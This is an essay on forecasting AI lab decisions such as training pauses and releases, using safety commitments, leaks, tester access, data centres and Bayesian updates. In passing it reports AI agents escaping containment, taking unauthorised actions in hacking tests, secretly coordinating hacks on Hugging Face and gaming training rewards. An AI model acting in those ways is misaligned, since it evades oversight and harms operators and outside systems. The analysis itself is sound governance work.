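Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2024, though with a fictional crisis. They had 214 national security experts play a war game between the United States and China, and had AI models play it too. The models broadly agreed with the humans but differed in the specific actions they chose, which are usually what a forecaster needs to predict.

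Past decisions also make a poor test if they appear in the model's training data. A model trained on text from 2024 may "predict" the invasion of Ukraine because that text describes it. A fair test needs decisions made after the training data ends, with the model's predictions recorded beforehand. Even then, the model has learned mostly from what a leader chose to say in public, so it might write a very good imitation of a Dario Amodei essay without having any information about last week's test results.

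### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Axios quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never announced a pause under it. Perhaps its safeguards always kept up, but outsiders had no good way to check, because Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself.

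Anthropic did act on another part of the policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with, for example, biological weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. A forecaster who relied on the old text would have correctly predicted that Anthropic would adopt its stricter standard, but not what the standard required.

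To predict whether a lab will follow its policy, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the condition that triggers a commitment is to arise, and how likely the commitment is to still be in the policy when it does. The second probability probably falls as the condition gets closer, because that is when the lab starts having to give something up to keep the commitment.

### OpenAI's "Critical" clause

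OpenAI's framework predicted the company's behavior better. On 7 August 2026 the company said it was slowing work on Astra, as the clause on Critical models required. It did so before it was certain that Astra had reached that level, although it could easily have argued for more tests first.

Earlier that week, OpenAI technical staff had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. Axios reports that one of them, Michael Dalton, described it as "consciously slowing down research". The audience therefore had some notice that OpenAI would accept delays for security, but not that Astra would cause the next one.

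The clause helped predict what OpenAI would do once it had the test result, but it was little help in predicting when the result would come or that the company would judge its safeguards sufficient within a month. It also did little to predict the other pauses that year, which OpenAI attributed to incidents, weak containment or unwanted behaviour rather than a Critical rating.

### Amodei's call to slow down

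Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that extra time would now be valuable.

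The actual commitments were narrower. Amodei explained that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which was to give a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The second step included limits on the pace of progress and required other companies and sometimes the government. The third was coordination with authoritarian states.

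Anthropic kept the specific promise quickly, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had such access. The essay had not promised the pretraining delay that followed in November.

The essay was more useful as evidence of what Amodei believed than as a list of commitments. Read as commitments, it implied that Anthropic would wait for its rivals before slowing down. Amodei had become more worried, he thought extra time was useful, and he had said so in a way that would make inaction embarrassing. Those were reasons to raise the probability of a delay, though not to predict six weeks or November. The commercial incentives he warned about in the same essay also apply to Anthropic, which was a reason to lower that probability.

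### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later, so the commitments allow a comparison across 16 companies.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues published detailed scores for all 16 companies, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

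A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, and Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what was public. The scores are best read as a measure of how far outsiders can confirm that the companies kept their word. This is still discouraging for a forecaster, because a promise about security may be most informative about conduct that nobody outside the company can see.

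At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, including Mistral and Zhipu. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft and said it would release a revised version within three months, by May, but didn't release it until August.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic signed, and its 2026 revision looks hard to reconcile with that promise.

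Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 company frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They assessed the documents, not whether companies followed them. A weak framework is easy to follow, so a company that has always followed its framework may have promised very little.

### Promises that nobody can score

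*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to write a forecasting question about whether labs would break their safety commitments, which was difficult because so many of the commitments were vague. Google DeepMind listed protections that "may" apply to its models. In its framework at the time, OpenAI wrote that it would "focus our efforts" on solving the safety problems of a Critical model. Anthropic promised security that would make theft of its weights by criminals and other non-state attackers "unlikely", but didn't specify how unlikely or who would judge.

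Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that Anthropic will break this last promise, and it later emerges that the company's security team put the risk of theft at 30%. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean below 50% will conclude that Anthropic kept the promise, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.04, close to the perfect score of 0. A reader who takes it to mean below 10% will conclude that Anthropic broke the promise, which gives a much worse score of 0.64.

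The post suggests counting something as a commitment only if it follows a word such as "will" or "shall" and is a condition for going ahead, and then interpreting it as leniently as possible. By this standard, Anthropic would have broken its promise about theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was not unlikely and then did nothing about it. This would settle most arguments, but a breach would be almost impossible to establish without a leak.

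The definition of reneging also has to specify whether rewriting a commitment counts. The post treats a company as reneging if it formally retracts or weakens a commitment, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision would seem to qualify by that standard. It would not qualify under a definition limited to breaking the policy in force. Both definitions are reasonable, but a forecaster should know which one applies before giving an estimate.

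The promises described above differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can check them.

| Promise | Who judges whether it applies | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause if it can't control its models (2023) | Anthropic | None | No announced pause, then removal |
| OpenAI will have safeguards during development of a Critical model | OpenAI | When the model reaches the threshold | Partial pause on Astra |
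| Signatories will publish safety frameworks (Seoul) | Anyone | February 2025 | Some did, several did not |
| xAI will revise its draft framework | Anyone | May 2025 | About three months late |
| Anthropic will give evaluators staff-like access (2026) | Anthropic and the evaluators | None | Access announced within weeks |

Only the Seoul and xAI promises had a date and a result that anyone could check, and both were promises to publish a document. The promises that matter most for a pause depend on the company's internal judgement. Even the meaning of a clear word such as "release" can be disputed. When Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without the usual safety report, critics accused it of breaking its pledges. Google replied that the release was experimental, and published a report some weeks later.

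### What a statement costs

A statement is informative to the extent that a leader who didn't mean it would be less likely to make it. Almost any chief executive will say that safety comes first. Suppose that 90% of leaders who would pause for safety say so, and so do 80% of those who wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a forecaster who starts with a 10% probability that a leader would pause should raise it to about 11% after hearing the statement. Now suppose that half of the leaders who would pause would also take engineers off a profitable product to work on safety, but only 5% of the others would. The ratio is 10, so seeing a leader do this should raise the forecaster's probability from 10% to about 53%.

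The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, by giving something up now whatever happens later, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty if they back down. Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to safety work is mostly the first kind. Its 2023 promise to pause was an attempt at the second, though a fairly weak one because the company could edit the promise. Removing the promise drew criticism, but Anthropic still went public later that year, so the penalty was evidently bearable.

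The law can also attach penalties to statements, as it does for what companies tell investors. In 2025 California passed a law under which large developers can be fined for not following their own published safety frameworks. They can still change the frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so forecasters can learn something from the revisions.

Statements that make a company look worse deserve particular attention. Anthropic gained freedom but no praise by withdrawing its promise, and a company that firmly intended to stop unilaterally would have had little reason to withdraw it. The withdrawal was therefore more credible than another assurance about safety would have been. It was good evidence that Anthropic did not want to be bound to pause, but weaker evidence that it would not choose to pause, as the November delay showed.

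## Signs that AI companies give off before a decision

Besides an executive's approval, releasing a model requires developers to add its name to apps, cloud companies to list it for their customers, outside testers to try it and someone to write the announcement. This work leaves traces that hobbyists, reporters and researchers spend a lot of time looking for. Grabo's method of listing the preparations therefore works better for releases than for pauses or internal deployment.

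### Model names in code and catalogues

A company's software has to contain a model's name before the company can switch the model on. Developers often publish this code days or weeks early, so anyone who inspects the app or web page may find the name before the model is released.

In the autumn of 2026, many of these finds concerned a model called Claude Fable 5.5. On 26 October, *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线* (梦瑶, 2026) reported that a developer had seen it listed as generally available in the catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The entry then disappeared. On 2 November, *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (爱范儿, 2026) reported that someone had found the name "Claude Mythos 5.5" in the source code of Anthropic's website.

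A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). A bet on a release by mid-November would have won, unless it specified Fable 5.5. Anthropic may have renamed the model, or Fable 5.5 may be a different one that it has not yet released. The article of 2 November also named GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released a model under that name within weeks.

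A lab can remove the names of unreleased models from its own code, but it has less control over its partners' code. On 16 October Microsoft added the unannounced "gpt-6.1-terra" to 18 test configurations in a public code repository, as the model that grades the results. Labs also use code names. In August developers found two in Anthropic's API, claude-marshmallow-eap and claude-melon-eap, where "eap" probably stands for "early access program". 机器之心's *刚刚，Claude两个新模型曝光* (2026) warned that a company may rename, merge or cancel such models before launch.

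The same article cites an estimate that Anthropic issues a significant update about every two weeks. At that rate, even if updates came at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 days would be about 88%. Finding a model's name can't raise that figure by much. A name is more useful for predicting which model is coming, though the Fable 5.5 finds were wrong about that.

### Unnamed models on comparison sites

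On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Labs enter unreleased models under made-up names to see how people rate them. In late April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site, and many users guessed it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. About two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o and confirmed that it had been testing versions of the model there.

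An unnamed model on Chatbot Arena is reasonable evidence that a lab is considering a general release, because a lab has little reason to collect the public's votes on a model it means to keep to itself. It is poor evidence that the lab will release that particular version. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before Llama 4 came out, and Meta launched only two Llama 4 models that April. Labs can also avoid giving this sign by paying for private testing.

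### Outside testers' access

Labs often let outside organisations test a model for dangerous abilities before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published dates; miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The gaps below show how much notice a forecaster would have had if they had learned of the access on its first day.

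| Model | Tester | Access or testing began | Launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | METR | 3 Sept 2024 | 12 Sept 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 Sept 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 days |

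Early testing used to give longer notice of a launch. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and testers of GPT-4o probably had about two and a half months. A European Union code of practice now describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. If labs followed it, testers would get access about a month before launch.

Few people could use this sign in time. Testers normally sign confidentiality agreements, and most of these dates became public only in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that labs publish alongside new models. Continuing access, such as METR now has at Anthropic, will also weaken the sign, because an evaluator who is always inside the company doesn't arrive shortly before a launch.

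A tester's complaint about lack of time may not mean that a release will be delayed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of the model because the experiments it wanted would have taken a significant amount of time.

### Testers' tweets and physicists' silence

Testers rarely talk about their work, but they might post less on Twitter when they are busy testing a model in the weeks before launch. Reworr checked this in *Predicting AI Releases Through Side Channels* by taking the names of about 30 red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave) from OpenAI's system cards, downloading their posts and comparing their activity with known release dates. The red-teamers posted slightly less before launches, but the signal was too weak to be reliable.

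Reworr blames the small number of accounts and Twitter's limits on downloading data. If 30 people each posted ten times a week, chance alone would typically move their total of 300 posts by about 17, or 6%, from one week to the next. Holidays and big news stories would move it further because they affect many people at once. With so few accounts, a forecaster could not tell a 5% dip from an ordinary quiet week. Reworr suggests adding more people and combining the posts with other indirect signs, such as code changes and hiring. That might help detect testing, but the testers would be just as busy if the lab later decided to withhold the model.

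People have inferred secret projects from silence before. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission and that the field's leading scientists were no longer publishing. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

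Flyorov was right, and he had a much clearer signal than Reworr. Physicists had published about 100 papers on fission in 1939, so a near-total stop was hard to explain by chance. Many physicists had moved to radar and other military work during the war, but that did not easily explain why papers on this one subject had vanished. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained reports of British work on a bomb.

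Outsiders can't easily repeat Flyorov's inference with AI labs, because the labs now keep most of their methods secret. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it was trained when it announced the model in 2023. If a lab never publishes such details, outsiders learn nothing when it omits them again. They could learn something if several labs had been publishing freely on a research topic and then stopped at about the same time.

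### Data centres, hiring and share prices

Data centres are the hardest sign to hide because they need land, permits, grid connections and months of building work. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the largest ones using satellite images, permits and company statements. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so analysts can estimate how much power a site can support by counting its cooling units.

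Outsiders can sometimes also tell whether equipment is running. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines from the air at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The company had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images showed 33 of the turbines giving off heat.

Data center construction shows well in advance what a lab will be able to do. Work on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, began in mid-2024, more than a year before the company said the site was operating. An unfinished site can also rule out a training run that depends on it. But a finished site reveals little about what the lab has decided, because the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run experiments.

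The same problem makes a pause almost impossible to see in satellite images. Suppose that a lab stops a training run that was using a fifth of a site's power and gives half of the run's chips to other projects. The site's power use falls by about a tenth, but maintenance could cause the same drop. The utility may have hourly readings, but it doesn't normally publish them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run beyond January if necessary. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether it does.

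Job advertisements also reveal plans months ahead, though mainly broad ones. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its work on dangerous capabilities. This might have been a sign of growing caution, or OpenAI might only have had a vacancy to fill. Staff transfers are a stronger signal because they take more commitment, but companies can make them privately. The public learned of Anthropic's transfers only from the essay in which Amodei announced the delay.

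Investors also react to secret projects, sometimes without knowing what they are reacting to. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know what fuel the United States was using in its new hydrogen bombs. His colleagues would not tell him, so he checked the share prices of companies that produced the candidate materials. One lithium producer's shares had risen far more than the rest. Alchian concluded in a paper that the fuel was lithium, and RAND quickly withdrew the paper. Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014 and found that the company's shares had risen 28% in March 1954, when the tests began, and 461% over the year.

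Alchian had a short list of possible answers and a supplier small enough for one buyer's orders to transform its business. The big suppliers of AI chips sell to every lab, so their share prices are weak evidence of one lab's plans. Anthropic's own shares are a newer source, but Nolan reports that they rose on news of the delay. Someone who knew in advance could easily have expected them to fall, so a forecaster would have trouble inferring a delay from the price. Suspicious bets on launch dates are easier to interpret, because the bettor has to name the event.

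### Leaks and staff remarks

Three examples of early signs from 2026 came from people or documents inside the labs. In each case, outsiders got some notice of an announcement, but the company had already made at least one important decision.

**Claude Mythos.** Anthropic confirmed the 26 March leak the same day, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Two security researchers had separately found the draft announcement in a public data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files.

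The cause was a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic closed the file store after Fortune told it about the problem. Five days later, it mistakenly exposed the source code of its coding tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Such errors may become easier to find because AI tools can now search large collections of public files for anything unusual.

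The draft stated that Anthropic had finished training Mythos and would first give it to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software. A forecaster who believed the draft would have had 12 days' notice of the restricted release on 7 April. But the draft also described the model as expensive to run and "not yet ready for general release", which might have led a reader to expect a general release soon afterwards. Anthropic had decided against one by 7 April, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

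**OpenAI's slowdown.** On Wednesday 5 August, Michael Dalton spoke at Black Hat about slowing research, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The next day, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) reported that many teams had put other work on hold. On Friday, OpenAI announced it was pausing some work on Astra.

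Dalton's talk fits the two-week pause in reinforcement learning better than it fits the Astra announcement two days later. The pause, which OpenAI disclosed on the 18th, had begun by 4 August at the latest, so Dalton was speaking during it or just after it ended. Tests of Astra were under way that week, but OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about the model until Thursday night, and nothing in the published remarks suggests that Dalton was referring to the tests. A listener who took the remark literally would have known of the pause 13 days before the public, but too late to forecast the decision.

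**Anthropic's delay.** *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Six days later, Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay to pretraining.

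In the article, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of "a recent model" to allow for more security. This was a better clue than the employees' fears. It was very probably the same delay that Amodei described the following Monday. If so, the delay was first reported publicly on 24 November, in a passing remark, and the essay added its length and dates.

Staff fears alone are a weak sign of a pause. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that warned of serious risks and asked for protection for people who speak out. Neither company announced a pause in the months that followed. Worried staff are also more likely than contented staff to talk to reporters. In this case, the fears were mostly about releasing models, whereas Anthropic delayed training one.

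Press reports can confuse a pause in training with a pause in release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly described a delay in training, but Fortune's headline reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its next model. A forecaster who relied on the Fortune headline could have scored a question about releases incorrectly.

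Labs have less control over a technical talk or an answer to a reporter than over a deliberate leak, because a speaker can reveal something without realising it is news.

### Few signs of a pause, fewer of internal use

| Sign | Decision it bears on | Notice so far | How it misleads | How easily a lab can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names in code and catalogues | Release | One to three weeks | Wrong version, cancelled models | Easily in its own code, less so in partners' |
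| Unnamed models on comparison sites | General release | About two weeks | Most test versions may never come out | Easily |
| Outside testers' access | Release | One to four weeks, but usually known only afterwards | The lab may still withhold the model | Easily |
| Testers posting less | Release | None that is reliable | Ordinary quiet weeks | With difficulty, but it hardly needs to |
| Data centres and power | Training | A year or more | The same chips have many uses | With great difficulty |
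| Hiring | Broad plans | Months | Routine vacancies | Partly |
| Leaked launch material | Release | 12 days for Mythos | Plans change | Usually, until someone makes a mistake |
| Staff remarks and fears | Pause | Days, often after the decision | Vague, and fears are common | Partly |
| Disclosed safety incidents | Pause | Days to weeks | The lab may carry on | Easily, unless it harms outsiders |
| Results beyond any public model | Internal deployment | None | The public model may be better than outsiders think | Easily |

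Most of the signs that have given useful notice come from the work of launching a product, so they help forecast releases. Their absence can sometimes be informative too. If a lab has promised a model by Friday and no name, tester or catalogue entry has turned up, a delay is more likely. But the delay could be a safety pause or just mean the model is unfinished, and a well-run launch might also leave no traces.

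Safety incidents remain the most useful sign of a pause. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests. It then paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The public learned of the pauses on 1 September. A forecaster who had read the July disclosures would have had good reason to suspect a pause but could not have confirmed it for several weeks.

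Internal deployment gives outsiders even fewer signs. Before letting staff use Mythos widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour. Even this careful company had never held such a review before. Outsiders learned of the model a month later, when a draft of its launch material leaked by mistake. Anthropic would not have written that draft if it had never planned to announce the model.

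Other internal models have become public in different ways, but also after the company had begun using or testing them. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed Model 2, which outperforms Mythos 5, in its August risk report. OpenAI began testing its internal research model on 7 May, according to Axios, and the public heard of it about eleven weeks later because the model had helped to break into Hugging Face. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A result like that is strong evidence that a lab has a better model than the ones it sells, but the lab chooses when to publish the result.

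Changes to a company's policies might one day give earlier notice of its decisions. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the version of its policy that dropped the promise to pause, and gave staff access to Mythos the same day. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet it. These two cases could easily be a coincidence, and companies revise their policies for many reasons. But revisions are public and dated, so outsiders can check whether the pattern continues.

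## From signs to a probability and a warning

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a particular frontier lab will pause training next month. None of the signs described so far can settle the question, but the forecaster can use a starting probability and a likelihood ratio for each sign to work out how far each should move the estimate. These inputs are uncertain, and the calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on them.

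### The starting probability

OpenAI and Anthropic began about three pauses in frontier training from January to November 2026. OpenAI began one in the summer and another in September, and Anthropic began one after its July incidents. Two companies over 11 months make 22 lab-months, so the base rate is about 14% per company per month.

The count depends on what qualifies as a pause. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused only its higher-risk environments, the practice tasks on which unreleased models do reinforcement learning. A forecaster looking for a full stop would leave that case out, which lowers the rate to 9%. Adding Anthropic's postponed pretraining run raises it to 18%. The post mentions two more candidates. In February the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards, and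 in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it repaired them.

The rate also depends on whether the question is about starting a pause or having one in force. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates OpenAI's first pause to late July. It lasted two weeks, so it ran into August. The second ended on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report on KSL. OpenAI therefore had a pause in force in July, August and September, and Anthropic had one in at least August, which makes four of 22 lab-months, or 18%.

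The choice of period matters more than either definition. All three pauses began between July and September, so counting only from July onwards gives 3 in 10, or 30%, while counting from January 2024 gives 3 in 70, or 4%. With only 22 months, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 35%, even if every month were an independent draw from the same process.

### Updating on two signs

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 3 to 19, for 3 months in which a pause began and 19 in which none did. When a sign appears, the forecaster multiplies the odds by that sign's likelihood ratio.

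Assume a ratio of 4 for a disclosed security incident and 3 for staff talking openly about a slowdown. Nobody has measured either number. A ratio of 4 would be right if, for example, labs disclosed an incident before 80% of pauses and in 20% of other months. Over 220 lab-months at the same base rate, incidents would then come before 24 of the 30 pauses and in 38 of the 190 other months. A pause would follow 24 of the 62 incidents, or 39%. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, and the second sign takes it further:

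3/19 × 4 = 12/19, and 12 ÷ (12 + 19) = 39%

12/19 × 3 = 36/19, and 36 ÷ (36 + 19) = 65%

On the same assumptions, a month without an incident divides the odds of a pause by 4, lowering the probability from 14% to 4%. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining without an incident. A forecaster who watched only for incidents would have given a pause that month about a 4% chance.

The assumed ratio for incidents may be too high. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that every major lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents, yet outsiders know of training pauses at only two of those labs. If the true ratio is 2, the two signs together bring the probability to 49%, well below 65%.

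### Two signs with one cause

Multiplying 4 by 3 is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether a pause is coming, an incident doesn't make staff any more likely to talk. It probably does, because it gives them something to talk about.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. The wave of incidents prompted the letter, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The incidents also led to the pauses. A forecaster who treated the incidents, the letter and staff remarks as separate signs would have counted much of the same evidence three times.

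If the incident and the staff talk instead have a combined likelihood ratio of 5, the odds become 15 to 19, or a probability of 44%. This is the same as giving the staff talk a ratio of only 1.25 once the forecaster knows about the incident.

| Pauses counted in 22 lab-months | Base rate | Both signs, if independent (× 12) | Both signs, if from one event (× 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (without Anthropic's partial pause) | 9% | 55% | 33% |
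| 3 | 14% | 65% | 44% |
| 4 (with Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 18% | 73% | 53% |

Five would be too low if staff help to cause pauses. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter, which Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, among others. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. But Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some environments so it had time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It would have needed that time with or without a letter, so a common cause seems the better explanation, at least for Anthropic.

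*Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (Bar, 2025) recounts that in 1973 Israeli analysts mistook Egypt's war preparations for an exercise. American intelligence accepted this reading and passed it back to the Israelis, who took it as confirmation. Forecasters would make the same mistake if they counted five news outlets repeating one leak about a lab as five separate signs.

### False alarms

Suppose a much better indicator caught 90% of pauses and gave a false alarm in only 10% of the months without one. Over 220 lab-months with 30 pauses, it would raise 27 correct alarms and 19 false ones. About 59% of its alarms would be correct, which is useful but less than readers might expect from a 90% detection rate.

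At a base rate of 1%, only 8% of the same detector's alarms would be right, making them nearly useless as predictions. Over 1,000 lab-months, it would catch 9 of the 10 pauses but raise 99 false alarms in the other 990 months. To reach 59% again, it would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of months without a pause to about 0.6%. A base rate of 1% may be realistic for a lab in a calmer year, or for a rarer decision such as abandoning a finished model.

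### When to act

A forecast becomes strategic warning when it reaches people early enough for them to prepare. Whether they should prepare depends on how much effort and money it would take and how much loss it would prevent.

Take an outside evaluator who might keep a team free next month in case the lab pauses and wants someone to review its new safeguards. Keeping the team free costs $40,000 in other work. If the pause comes and no team is free, the evaluator will have to spend an extra $100,000 on help at short notice. Call the cost of acting C, the loss it avoids L and the probability of a pause p. Acting costs C whatever happens, while not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

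p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Here the threshold is 40%. The estimate of 44% is just above it, so the evaluator should keep the team free. That estimate counts Anthropic's partial pause as a pause. Without it, the base rate would include only two pauses, the estimate would be 33%, and the evaluator should not keep the team free.

L includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If a free team would save the evaluator only half of the $100,000, the threshold doubles to 80%. Thresholds vary widely between people. A reporter who can spend $100 on preparation to avoid missing a story worth $10,000 should do so whenever the probability is above 1%, and so needs no sign. Forecasters should therefore publish the probability itself, because a bare "warning" would come too late for the reporter or too early for someone with more to lose from a false alarm.

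False alarms can also damage trust. The detector's first three alarms would all be false about 7% of the time at the 14% base rate, but 77% of the time at a base rate of 1%. After three false alarms, many officials would have stopped listening. Ikani lists distrust of the person giving the warning, lack of time and political motives among the reasons decision-makers discard warnings.

The rule can include this damage. If a false alarm costs a further F in lost trust, acting makes sense when

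p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

With F at $50,000, the evaluator's threshold rises from 40% to 60%. An estimate of 44% no longer meets it, but 65% still does. Forecasters may keep quiet about real risks to protect their reputations. Publishing probabilities helps with this as well, because someone who said 44% considered a pause less likely than not, and so has not raised a false alarm if no pause follows.

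### Deception and undecided leaders

A lab that knows which signs outsiders watch can hide them. Suppose it delays disclosing half of the incidents that precede its pauses. Outsiders then see an incident before 40% of pauses, down from 80%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2. A month without a disclosed incident also becomes less reassuring, now lowering the probability of a pause only from 14% to 11%.

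A company can mislead forecasters without lying. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents it reported on 30 July. That pause was very probably under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic made its 14 August statement. The statement may still have been accurate, since it concerned the dangers of more capable models and the pause was to repair test and training systems. But anyone who took it to mean that Anthropic was training as usual would have lowered their estimate of the chance of a pause when they should have raised it.

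An insider's reassurance is weak evidence if the insider would give it whether or not it was true. In June 2010 Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, presented a scenario in which Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, fell from power. A senior American intelligence official thought it highly unlikely, because the head of Egyptian intelligence had given assurances that the succession was under control. Mubarak was out of office eight months later.

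A different problem arises when the executives themselves have not decided. By late August 2026, OpenAI had ended its two-week pause and announced new safeguards, and a forecaster could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the chance of another pause in September. But a model escaped on 20 September, and the company stopped training within days. Kahn notes that the escape was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had acknowledged since announcing those safeguards.

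Forecasters can allow for this by estimating the trigger separately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a test due on the 15th will find something alarming, an 80% chance that the lab will pause if it does, and an 8% chance that it will pause anyway. The overall probability of a pause is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 44%. Until the 15th, even someone who sat in on the executives' meetings could not improve on that estimate. On that day it should rise to 80% or fall to 8%, so a forecaster who updates once a month would miss the most informative moment.

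### Warnings that change the outcome

In October 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. A forecaster could have put the chance of another escape and pause at 40% just before that report. If OpenAI then repaired the flaws and nothing escaped, the forecast would look too high, even if it was right when the forecaster made it.

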